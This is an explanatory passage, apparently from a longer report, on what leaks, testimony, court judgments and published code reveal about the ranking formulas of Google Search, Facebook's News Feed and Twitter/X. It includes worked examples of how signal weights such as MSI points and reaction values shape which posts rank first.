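Google tests ranking changes with about 16,000 human raters around the world. Engineers take a sample of queries, perhaps 15,000, and raters assess the results. Their assessments produce an Information Satisfaction (IS) score, which Google uses as its main measure of search quality. To give a sense of scale, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point.

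Raters' judgments give Google some evidence from outside the formula about whether it serves its purpose, but this evidence is imperfect. According to internal documents from 2018 and 2021 described by Search Engine Land, raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge popularity and sometimes undervalue fresh results.

Google also uses the ratings to tune its curves and train its machine-learned signals. A system fitted to raters' judgements should score well with raters, even where they disagree with ordinary users. Partly for this reason, Google's live experiments, which measure what users do, are a useful second check.

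### Machine-learned signals

Google began using deep learning in ranking in 2015 with RankBrain, which adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results because it takes too much computing power to run on more. The later DeepRank uses BERT, a language model. Another system, RankEmbed, turns the query and the page into lists of numbers, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products to get a score. If a query were (0.8, 0.1) and a page (0.9, 0.2), the score would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Real lists are much longer and their entries have no set meaning, so an engineer can't trace the score to something like the page's links or headline.

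Nayak testified that DeepRank had learned something about language and the world, but that he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" of what it had learned. He also said that handing all of ranking over to such systems would be risky because ranking would become very hard to control.

Google has tried to restore some of the lost transparency. According to the notes of Nayak's call, the company's engineers found they could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two sets gave better results. Kim described a system called eDeepRank that is similarly meant to make language-model signals more transparent, but said he knew little about its details.

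How much this helps depends on how much of the score the breakdown leaves unexplained. Suppose a learned score of 0.74 splits into 0.45 for topic, 0.25 for quality and 0.04 that nobody can explain. An engineer could work with that, but if the unexplained part were 0.50, the named parts would explain little about why the page ranked where it did. The two engineers gave no such figures.

The notes also leave some doubt about how well the learned signals handle rare queries. In the 2025 call, Nayak said RankEmbed could perform poorly on them, but in 2023 he had testified that its later version, RankEmbedBERT, helped particularly with them. The two statements may refer to different versions.

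Google was rethinking its whole search system in early 2025, with a larger role for language models. Kim's statement that almost every signal is hand-crafted describes the system at that time and may be less accurate now.

### The Google and Yandex leaks

Before the calls, two leaks had given outsiders long lists of names. In 2024, internal documentation for Google's Content API Warehouse became public. It described about 14,000 attributes, or fields in which Google's systems can store information, but gave no weights. Outsiders also learned from it about parts of the system such as the twiddlers, which Nayak later confirmed.

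The 14,000 attributes and the roughly 100 raw signals count different things. An attribute may hold a signal, an input to one, or information that ranking doesn't use. The documentation didn't show which attributes affected the final score, so an attribute's presence proved only that Google had a place to store that information.

The other leak, in January 2023, was of source code from Yandex, Russia's largest search engine. It included about 1,900 named ranking factors, many labelled as unused or out of date. Code can show how a program calculates a factor, which a description of a field can't. But a factor's name and calculation don't show how much it changes the final order once a trained model has combined it with hundreds of others.

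In the earlier example, someone who knew that topicality combined anchors, body and clicks, and knew the raw values for both pages, could still get the ranking wrong without the coefficients. If they guessed 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, page A would score 1.3 and page B 1.8, which reverses the true order.

Kim made the same point about the Google leak. The leaked documents named components of the ranking system but didn't give the curves and thresholds, or enough information to work them out. The calls added the general form of the rule and the main groups of signals, but they didn't give the coefficients either.

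### Whether logs would reveal the signals

Kim added that the data would probably be enough. If Google had to hand over queries, clicks and web addresses, competitors could easily work out the main groups of signals. The quality score would be especially easy to work out because it changes little between queries. Kim said Google had also put a great deal of work into deciding when to show the box that offers help to people who search about suicide, and someone with the logs could find the rule without repeating that work.

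Nayak described another method, called distillation, in which engineers train a new model to imitate an existing system's output. They would give the model many queries along with Google's ranking of the results, and adjust it until its own ranking matched. Nayak said even hundreds of examples would be enough to approximate certain signals.

These arguments supported Google's case against sharing data, and the plaintiffs disputed them. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in a brief that Google could share data about its index without risk of reverse engineering. The department also had an interest in the matter, since it was asking for the data.

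Under questioning, Allan was more cautious than the engineers. He testified that rivals with the data could improve their systems, but did not say they could match Google's quality. They might copy some components, he said, but "it would be a long slog to get through all of them". Judge Amit Mehta called Google's concern about imitation "overstated" in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025). He reasoned that rivals would still have to build the technology to use the data, and would not receive the quality and popularity signals or Google's models.

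The engineers' claim is most convincing for simple decisions. The help box either appears or doesn't, so a large enough log would show roughly where the boundary lies. The order of ten results is harder to interpret, because more than 100 signals influence it and different coefficients can produce the same order.

A competitor only needs a model that ranks pages as well as Google does, but an auditor also needs to understand how the model works. A copy could help an auditor predict Google's results, but if it is a neural network, it may be no easier to explain than the original. The logs would still be valuable because they would show what millions of people saw and how they responded. An auditor would need them to test Kim's claim.

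### What Google must disclose, and to whom

The plaintiffs had asked for every signal derived even partly from user data, but the September ruling granted only part of their request. Mehta compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of other signals beneath it. If one block at the bottom came from user data, the proposal would have forced Google to reveal everything that rested on it, including signals produced mainly by engineering.

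Mehta refused to order disclosure of the quality signals because most of their inputs come from sources other than user data. He also refused to order disclosure of the popularity signal. Two exhibits, one of them the notes of Kim's call, indicated that it used data from Google's Chrome browser, but the plaintiffs hadn't shown how much it depended on such data.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on December 5, lists two kinds of data that Google must provide. One describes the web pages in its index. For each page, Google must give an identifier, the web address, any duplicates, the times Google first saw and last crawled it, a spam score and a device-type marker. The spam score is the only item that is a judgement of the page's worth. Each recipient gets this data once.

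The other kind is the user data behind RankEmbed and Glue. Glue extends Navboost to features such as maps and images, and its records include queries, the results Google showed, and users' clicks and hovers. Google must provide this data at least twice, with privacy safeguards. It doesn't have to disclose algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models, and the plaintiffs had said they were not seeking the final IR scores. A recipient could therefore see which page came first, but not the breakdown Nayak saw on the debugging screen.

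Privacy filters could remove much of the user data. When Google shared search data under a European competition law, its filters excluded 99% of queries, according to evidence in the September ruling. Rare queries are the most likely to identify someone, and outsiders also have the least information about them. *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a Tech Policy Press article by Knight-Georgetown Institute staff, argued that occasional disclosures would be of doubtful use to rivals, since Google has said that 15% of each day's queries are new.

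Only a "Qualified Competitor" can receive the data. The company must meet security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. Mehta explained in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the judgment, that the company must also prove each year that it still qualifies. A university or consumer group that only wanted to study Google's ranking would not qualify.

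Recipients also can't sell the data or share it, even with researchers, without permission from the court or its Technical Committee, a body of experts that helps enforce the judgment. Their licence lets them use the data only to serve users of a search engine, search advertising or an AI product. Competitors can also license Google's ranked results for some of their users' searches, but the judgment excludes synthetic queries, so they can't use this service to test the ranking with automated searches.

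The judgment requires Google to report certain changes to its search ad auction to the Technical Committee and the plaintiffs, and either to disclose each change publicly or to explain why it need not. It has no equivalent requirement for changes to the ranking of ordinary results.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google asked the court to overturn the finding, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. If Google wins, the disclosure requirements would lose their legal basis. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want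 DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

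## Leaked internal documents on Facebook's News Feed

Outsiders have seen many of the numbers that people chose for Facebook's News Feed formula, along with staff arguments about them, but not the complete formula. The records on Google, by contrast, show the form of a ranking formula without its coefficients. Most of the Facebook material comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the company's Civic Integrity team. In 2021 Haugen's lawyers gave internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress, and 17 news organisations obtained redacted copies. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues put the total at more than 1,300 documents.

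### The point system

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and people were writing fewer original posts. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that ranking would also favour posts that spark "conversations and meaningful interactions between people", but he gave no point values.

The company had an internal scale for these meaningful social interactions, or MSI. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz found the scale in a staff note dated December 21, 2017.

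| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were: 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group, and 0.3 if they were strangers. Accounts of the scale differ slightly. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* lists an RSVP at 30 points and a reply to an invitation at 5, perhaps from another version.

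Suppose that 150 friends like a wedding photograph, and that friends' interactions count in full. The photograph scores 150 points. Under a news story, 20 strangers argue, each in one comment of five or more different words. The story scores 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points. It scores higher than the photograph because each comment starts out worth 30 likes and is still worth nine after the multiplier for strangers removes 70% of its value.

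Staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, which helped staff set the multipliers for closeness. For the types of interaction, staff also used experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. So "meaningful" partly meant likely to get the recipient to post again, which Facebook needed at the time.

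Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed limited, since the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant research inside and outside the company had led to MSI, and that Facebook had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before launch.

### A measure of success and a ranking rule

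The MSI scale was first of all a metric that counted what people had already done. Hagey and Horwitz describe it as a point system "used to measure its success", and the December note lists its numbers as the final weights for the metric. A ranking formula applies its weights to predicted actions, so a 2% chance of a 30-point significant comment would add 0.6 points.

In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) describe some of the same values as weights in the ranking algorithm. They report that a reaction counted for five likes and a reply for up to 30, which matches the metric. The two sets of numbers were evidently related, but the match doesn't show that Facebook copied the whole scale into its ranking formula.

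A metric can influence a feed even if none of its numbers appear in the formula. If managers approve a ranking change only when MSI rises in an A/B test, engineers will settle on weights that produce more 30-point comments. Facebook's internal announcement *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* uses the term for both a ranking model and a company metric. Staff planned to remove a model called "Downstream Share MSI" from ranking while watching MSI itself as one of the company's "core growth metrics".

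Changing the metric also makes it harder to compare results over time. If Facebook stops giving points for a certain reaction, total MSI falls even if nobody behaves differently.

### The reaction emoji, 2017–2020

In 2016, Facebook added love, haha, wow, sad and angry reactions to the like button. Merrill and Oremus traced how much weight News Feed's ranking gave each reaction over the following years.

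| Period | Angry | Love | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Facebook chose the first value because picking an emoji takes an extra step, so it probably reflects a stronger impression than a like. The company also tended to give new features high weights to encourage people to use them. In public, it told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

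One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. "It's possible," a colleague answered. A person who clicks the angry face may be objecting to a post, but the click makes the system more likely to show similar ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once publicly encouraged users to click the angry face to show dislike.

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, toxic political posts, and misinformation about politics and health. Researchers that year also described political figures as "weaponizing" the reaction. In April 2019 the company began demoting posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but the documents do not make clear where the demotion applied or what it achieved.

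In July 2019 staff proposed cutting several reactions to the value of a like or to nothing. A version from late that year would have kept love and sad at four. One employee thought this would be easier than identifying toxic comments automatically and would raise fewer policy concerns. But it required executives to accept that some emotions should count for more than others. At the last minute the company decided against applying the change worldwide, a decision a staff member later attributed to caution.

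The same proposal came up again in a debate about content that might undermine democratic norms, and failed again. Research showing that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts finally helped to change the decision. Staff also consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", according to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes.

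These reactions also meant different things in different places. In a December 2019 note, an employee explained that people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult when it appeared on a post that wasn't a joke. Facebook gave it the same weight there as elsewhere.

### How much the angry reaction counted

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to how Merrill and Oremus's article presented this history. The article's headline contrasted five points for anger with one for a like, although love also got five. Weekly totals in a 2020 document strengthen the objection, with 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry ones. However, Techdirt wrongly wrote in its own version that the 2018 cut applied only to the angry reaction.

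There were therefore about 26 love reactions and 147 likes for every angry reaction. At five points each, love reactions would have earned 55 billion points a week and angry reactions 2.1 billion. Angry reactions would have earned 1.8% of the combined points from likes, love and anger, and a smaller share if comments, reshares and the other reactions were included. On these totals, the five-point weight mainly rewarded posts that drew love reactions.

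But a feed ranks posts against one another, so it matters which posts get the angry reactions. In an invented example that counts reactions as the metric does, a birth announcement gets 100 likes, 20 loves and 1 angry face, and a false rumour gets 40 likes, 2 loves and 40 angry faces.

| Value of the angry reaction | Birth announcement | False rumour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 + 100 + 5 = 205 | 40 + 10 + 200 = 250 |
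| 0 | 100 + 100 + 0 = 200 | 40 + 10 + 0 = 50 |

Setting the value to zero removes 2% of the announcement's points and 80% of the rumour's. Anger could therefore be a tiny part of the site's total and still a large part of what lifted certain posts. The 2019 findings support this reply because they concern concentration. They don't show how many posts changed rank because of anger, which depends on all the other terms in the score. A rumour that makes people angry also tends to collect comments, and a significant comment was worth six times as much as an angry face.

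When Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on the site did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. That is fair for the final cut, from 1.5 to zero, but an earlier cut from five might have had a different effect. In the same round of changes, Facebook also raised the weights of the love and sad reactions and stopped counting single-character comments. (A comment consisting of a full stop had been worth 15 likes.) Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the improvements were or whether staff tested the angry weight separately.

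### What staff learned about MSI in 2018 and 2019

The change did much of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using the site each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, citing a November 2019 note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. The two reports may use different measures or comparison groups.

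The effect also varied by country. By April 2018 staff had found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where Facebook used a mixture of MSI and recommended video. Early in 2019, a little over a year after launch, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that divisive posts were spreading best. One BuzzFeed list about white people had collected 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

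A Facebook researcher then checked part of the complaint. "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a memo from November 2018, reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers. This correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, because alarming news may attract both clicks and negative comments. It was still a reason to doubt that comments measured anything meaningful to the people writing them.

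Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

Political parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, and nobody in this account had independently counted the posts. But if the algorithm did lead parties to write angrier posts, an ordinary A/B test would have missed the effect, because each party writes the same posts for everyone and both groups of users would have seen them.

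Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that many of them had been growing for decades. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, thought Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but that its platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

### Reshares and downstream MSI

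Facebook's researchers put much of the blame on reshares, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach a viewer who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

Staff later focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. It raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A simplified version of the rule is

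value = direct interactions + P(share) × interactions expected after the share

This example compares a friend's photograph with a political post, using invented probabilities and the MSI points as weights. The viewer has a 40% chance of liking the photograph and a 4% chance of writing a significant comment, which gives 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. For the political post, the chances are 10% for a like, 2% for a significant comment and 2% for a plain reshare, which gives 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. The photograph would rank first on these scores alone, but the system also expects that a reshare of the political post would draw four significant comments from other people. That adds 0.02 × 4 × 30 = 2.4 and puts the political post ahead with 3.2. Three-quarters of its score comes from comments other people might write after a reshare, even though there is a 98% chance that the viewer won't reshare it.

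In early tests, reducing this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other kinds of content. According to Stepanov's April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not think the company could "go broad". "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote.

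The proposal was to change the ranking rule, and MSI was the metric used to judge it. Since the downstream term existed to find posts that generate comments and shares, removing it would probably lower MSI. The metric could not count preventing an argument about a false story as a gain, so a change that worked as intended could look harmful. More than a year later, Facebook announced wider tests of a related change for political content.

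*Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes in more detail how staff tested such proposals. They wanted to know which of three changes best reduced inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence. The first would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares, the second would demote posts at a reshare depth of two or more, and the third would remove the downstream share model for all content. The experiment was to run for one month. Each test group would include about 1% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States, and another 1% would serve as a control group.

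None of the three required Facebook to judge what a post said. This was an advantage because the software that identified political posts missed many of them in these countries, so the existing fix for political and health posts was weakest in some of the places where staff feared violence. Staff also thought changes to how sharing worked were easier to defend than rulings on individual posts.

The announcement describes the plan but not the results. In the comments, one employee pointed out that the linked evidence on reshare depth covered only the United States. A colleague answered that depth demotions had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The stated aim was to find the best change "or combination", but a design with three test groups and a control could not have compared every combination.

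### Scores without an upper limit

Facebook dealt with harmful posts that it did not delete mainly by demoting them, often by cutting a post's score in half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, according to Merrill and Oremus.

A demotion works only if it lowers a post's score below those of competing posts, so an extremely high score can defeat it. If the system halves a post's score from 500 to 250, the post falls behind a competitor at 300. A post at one billion still has 500 million after the same demotion, and the system would have to halve its score 22 times to bring it below 300. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

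The demotion failed for the posts with the highest scores, which the system was already most likely to show. Most demoted posts did fall in the ranking, so a test that averaged over all of them could easily have found the demotion effective.

The article doesn't explain how a score could get so high. A probability can't exceed 1, so if a viewer were certain to take all seven actions in the MSI table, the points would total 1 + 5 + 5 + 15 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 116, which is below the average score. The ranking score must therefore have used a different scale or included other terms. Predicted counts, such as the number of comments a reshare will produce, have no fixed upper limit. Boosts can also multiply one another, so six tenfold boosts would turn a score of 300 into 300 million.

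Facebook wanted people to broadcast, so it gave live video one of the largest known boosts, a weight of up to 600 times. An internal document linked this to "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos". After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the company capped the weight at 60. It is unclear from the reporting whether the weight multiplied the whole score. If it did, a live video that would otherwise score 300 could reach 180,000 under the old limit and 18,000 under the new one. Even half of either score would be far above that of an average post.

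Capping the total score is one possible fix. With a limit of 500, the billion-point post would start at 500 and fall to 250 after the demotion. But every post above the limit would then tie, and engineers would need another rule to order them. Merrill and Oremus don't report how Facebook dealt with the problem. Someone who had read the company's list of demotions, or even knew that they halved the score, would have had no reason to suspect that the problem existed.

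### The ranking failure of 2021–2022

A separate leak revealed another failure. In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The system should have been suppressing posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly found to spread false claims, but views of their posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report obtained by The Verge for *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

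The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on March 11, 2022. They traced it to a software bug that dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until the first surge. The Verge's account doesn't connect the bug with the unlimited scores that staff discovered in 2019.

The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". That share appears to describe how much of the feed the fault could have affected; it doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful. The Verge clarified after publication that the 30% figure applies to views of repeat offenders.

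That figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the demotion normally did. If the demotion had stopped working completely for these accounts, a 30% rise would mean it normally removed only 23% of their views, since 1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23. If it normally removed half, a complete failure would have doubled their views, so a 30% rise would mean it kept working for some posts or some of the time.

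Meta, the company's new name by then, confirmed the incident. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had demoted posts inconsistently on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and denied any meaningful long-term effect. The bug had not affected Facebook's ability to delete posts that broke its rules. Osborne added that only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for demotion. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) pointed out that he gave no data, and that nobody outside the company could tell how many posts the bug had affected or how many extra views they had received.

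Both descriptions can be true if the demoted posts were a small share of the feed. For example, a 30% rise in a category that makes up 1% of views would raise its share to only about 1.3%. Which figure matters more depends on whether the concern is the average user or the people who saw those accounts.

Facebook's engineers had the code, the logs and live experiments, but still took about five months to fix the fault. At some point they had also lost a tool for explaining why a post ranked where it did. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a post by an employee who regretted losing it. At Google, Pandu Nayak could still open a breakdown of each result's score in 2025.

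### What the leak leaves out

Haugen worked on a team that looked for harm, and she chose which documents to copy, so the collection is likely to contain more about failures than about changes that worked. The number of alarming memos can't be used to estimate how often ranking changes went wrong. Many of the documents are conversations on an internal discussion board, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. They are good evidence that somebody raised a concern on a given date, but weaker evidence that the person was right or that senior managers had read the post.

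Staff also disagreed about ranking. In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee wrote that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off. But the employee argued that ranking also let users keep "bad" friendships without any downside, which discouraged personal posts and let bad content spread further. Colleagues disputed this in the comments.

More gaps arose during publication. Gizmodo, a technology site, released many of the documents with help from outside experts but withheld parts one and three of a series explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information about Meta. Harvard's FBarchive, open to registered users since October 2023, holds more than 800 documents in about 20,000 images, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

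The published material contains no complete list of value weights for any date. It includes a few dozen numbers at most, while Facebook used more than 10,000 signals. Without the rest, nobody outside the company can recalculate a post's score or work out how often a weight of five put an angry post above a friendly one.

### Evidence from trials in 2026

Lawsuits over the effects of Meta's products on young people have since brought more internal records into court. In February 2026, Arvind Narayanan told a New Mexico court that Meta had used the term "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement and that this misled users (Hughes, 2026, *For Meta, 'meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*). In May, a computer scientist asked the judge there to order Meta to make safety count as much as engagement in its recommendation formula for minors (Salvatore, 2026,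 *Meta's Algorithm Needs Revamps, Judge Hears In $3.7B Trial*). Such an order would require someone to choose a measure of safety and decide its weight, which Facebook's staff had found difficult to do for "meaningful" interactions.

MLex (2026) reported that in August a jury saw a 2023 chat in which a Meta employee wrote that "the algorithm is absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", for teenagers as well as adults. The same month, according to MLex, a Meta executive told a Tennessee jury that Instagram's algorithm was not tuned to maximise time spent, because that would make its advertising less lucrative. The two statements are compatible, since engagement can mean comments and shares, and Facebook introduced MSI expecting those to rise while time spent fell.

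In a federal trial in Oakland, states submitted a 2016 email giving Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. The trials appear to have produced evidence about goals rather than new value weights. A senior data analyst told the Tennessee jury that Meta should keep its user research private because a famous leak had shown that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

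### The formula as Meta describes it now

Meta began publishing a longer list of the signals and predictions behind the Facebook feed in June 2023, with *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). The list refers to over 100 prediction models. It sorts them into three groups by how useful they are in determining whether a post is valuable, but lists each group alphabetically and gives no weights.

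In Facebook's News Feed ranking, an angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017 and for nothing in late 2020. Meta now uses its prediction that a viewer will react angrily to reduce a post's distribution, but the size of the penalty is not public.

Other parts of the old system have recognisable successors. One is a prediction of how likely the viewer is to "meaningfully interact" with a post through some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time on it. Meta doesn't disclose how much each action counts, which the leaked MSI table showed for 2018.

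The list also still includes predictions of what happens after a share. The group of predictions that Meta tends to use most includes how many more comments or replies a post will get if the viewer comments on or shares it. This resembles downstream MSI, the term that Facebook reduced for political and health posts in 2020. The list doesn't specify whether those reductions still apply.

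## Published source code from Twitter and X

Twitter published much of its recommendation code at the end of March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. In 2026 the company, by then renamed X, published the code of a redesigned system, and later the value weights. Outsiders could therefore read a scoring formula together with its numerical values, which they could not do for Google or Facebook.

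### The 2023 formula

The 2023 system fetched candidate posts from several sources, ranked them with a neural network called the heavy ranker, and then filtered out posts such as those from blocked authors or those the viewer had already seen. *Going Viral on Twitter by Reverse-Engineering The Algorithm*, a secondary account, puts the number of signals at around 6,000. The heavy ranker used these signals to produce its ten predictions.

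The main code gave every value weight a default of 0.0, as *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* points out, so the formula in that code alone would have scored every post at zero. The real values were in a separate repository. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists most of them by parameter name, and Social Media Today describes the predicted actions.

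| Predicted action by the viewer | Value weight |
|---|---|
| Replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Replies | 13.5 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post there | 12 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies to a post in it | 11 |
| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
| Retweets | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Watches at least half of the video | 0.005 |
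| Mutes or blocks the author, or asks to see less | −74 |
| Reports the post | −369 |

Some early reports gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, instead of 13.5 times. They may have relied on an earlier version of the file, which Twitter had already revised once by the time Narayanan wrote about it.

Reports carry so much weight that even a small chance of one can outweigh everything else in a post's score. Suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 30% chance of liking a post, 5% of retweeting it, 10% of replying, and 2% of writing a reply that the author engages with. These add 0.15 + 0.05 + 1.35 + 1.50 = 3.05. A 1% chance of a report subtracts 3.69, about as much as a 27% chance of a reply would add, and leaves the post at −0.64.

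At a 0.1% chance of a report, the same post would score 2.68. The score turns negative above about 0.83%, so a small error in the estimated chance can decide whether the viewer sees the post. Without the trained model, nobody outside Twitter could tell how often its estimates came near that level.

### What the 2023 release left out

Twitter had withheld the trained model and the data behind it, and a programmer who had searched the code told Fortune there was "zero of the good trained model data anywhere" (Robison, 2023, *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion*). Narayanan, at the Knight First Amendment Institute, considered data much more important than code. Models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

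Readers also misinterpreted what Twitter had released. A widely shared summary, which Social Media Today reprinted, gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, traces these numbers to the code for search. In the feed's formula, which was also published, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, so a user who followed the summary would have reversed the feed's priorities.

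The code also contained labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican". *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes someone who took them as proof of special treatment. NYU CSMaP describes the labels as tracking code, which Twitter deleted after the release. A company can use such labels to check whether a ranking change helps or harms a group of authors, without the labels affecting anyone's score.

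In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew more views than Musk's. The code Twitter released six weeks later might not show such a change, because engineers could have removed the multiplier by then or kept it in a settings file outside the published code. Published code describes one version of a system on one day, so an outsider needs a record of the live settings to check any other day.

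The code was still useful for studying the design. Amnesty International (2025) examined it to assess X's part in the 2024 racist riots in the UK, when false claims that the perpetrator of an attack was a Muslim immigrant or asylum-seeker spread on the platform. The weights support part of the argument that X's design contributed, because a predicted reply raises a post's score whether the reply is friendly or angry. They can't show how many more people saw a particular false claim as a result. Measuring that would require X's logs and a comparison with another formula.

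Researchers can also rebuild the ranker from the published design, train it on data they have collected and measure how varied its feeds are. This test shows what this kind of formula tends to do, but the results apply to Twitter's own feed only to the extent that the researchers' data resembles Twitter's.

### One model in place of thousands of signals

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm, including the code for advertisements, within seven days and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X published the first version on January 20.

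The new system gets posts from two main sources. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the viewer follows. Phoenix finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It turns the viewer and each post into lists of numbers and compares them, much as Google's RankEmbed does with queries and pages.

A second part of Phoenix then ranks both groups. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and is adapted from Grok-1, a model from Musk's AI company xAI. Engineers no longer have to invent a signal such as "share of this author's posts that the viewer liked last month", because the model can learn a similar pattern from the viewer's history.

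X also prevents candidate posts from influencing one another's predictions, unlike Kuaishou's newer system, so a post gets the same prediction whichever other posts are in its batch. X can therefore store and reuse scores, and an auditor with the model could test one post at a time.

The first release gave the formula as a weighted sum but omitted the values of the weights. The scoring code quoted in skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* refers to constants such as "FAVORITE_WEIGHT" and "REPLY_WEIGHT", but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld their values "for security reasons". The release disclosed less about the weights than the one in 2023.

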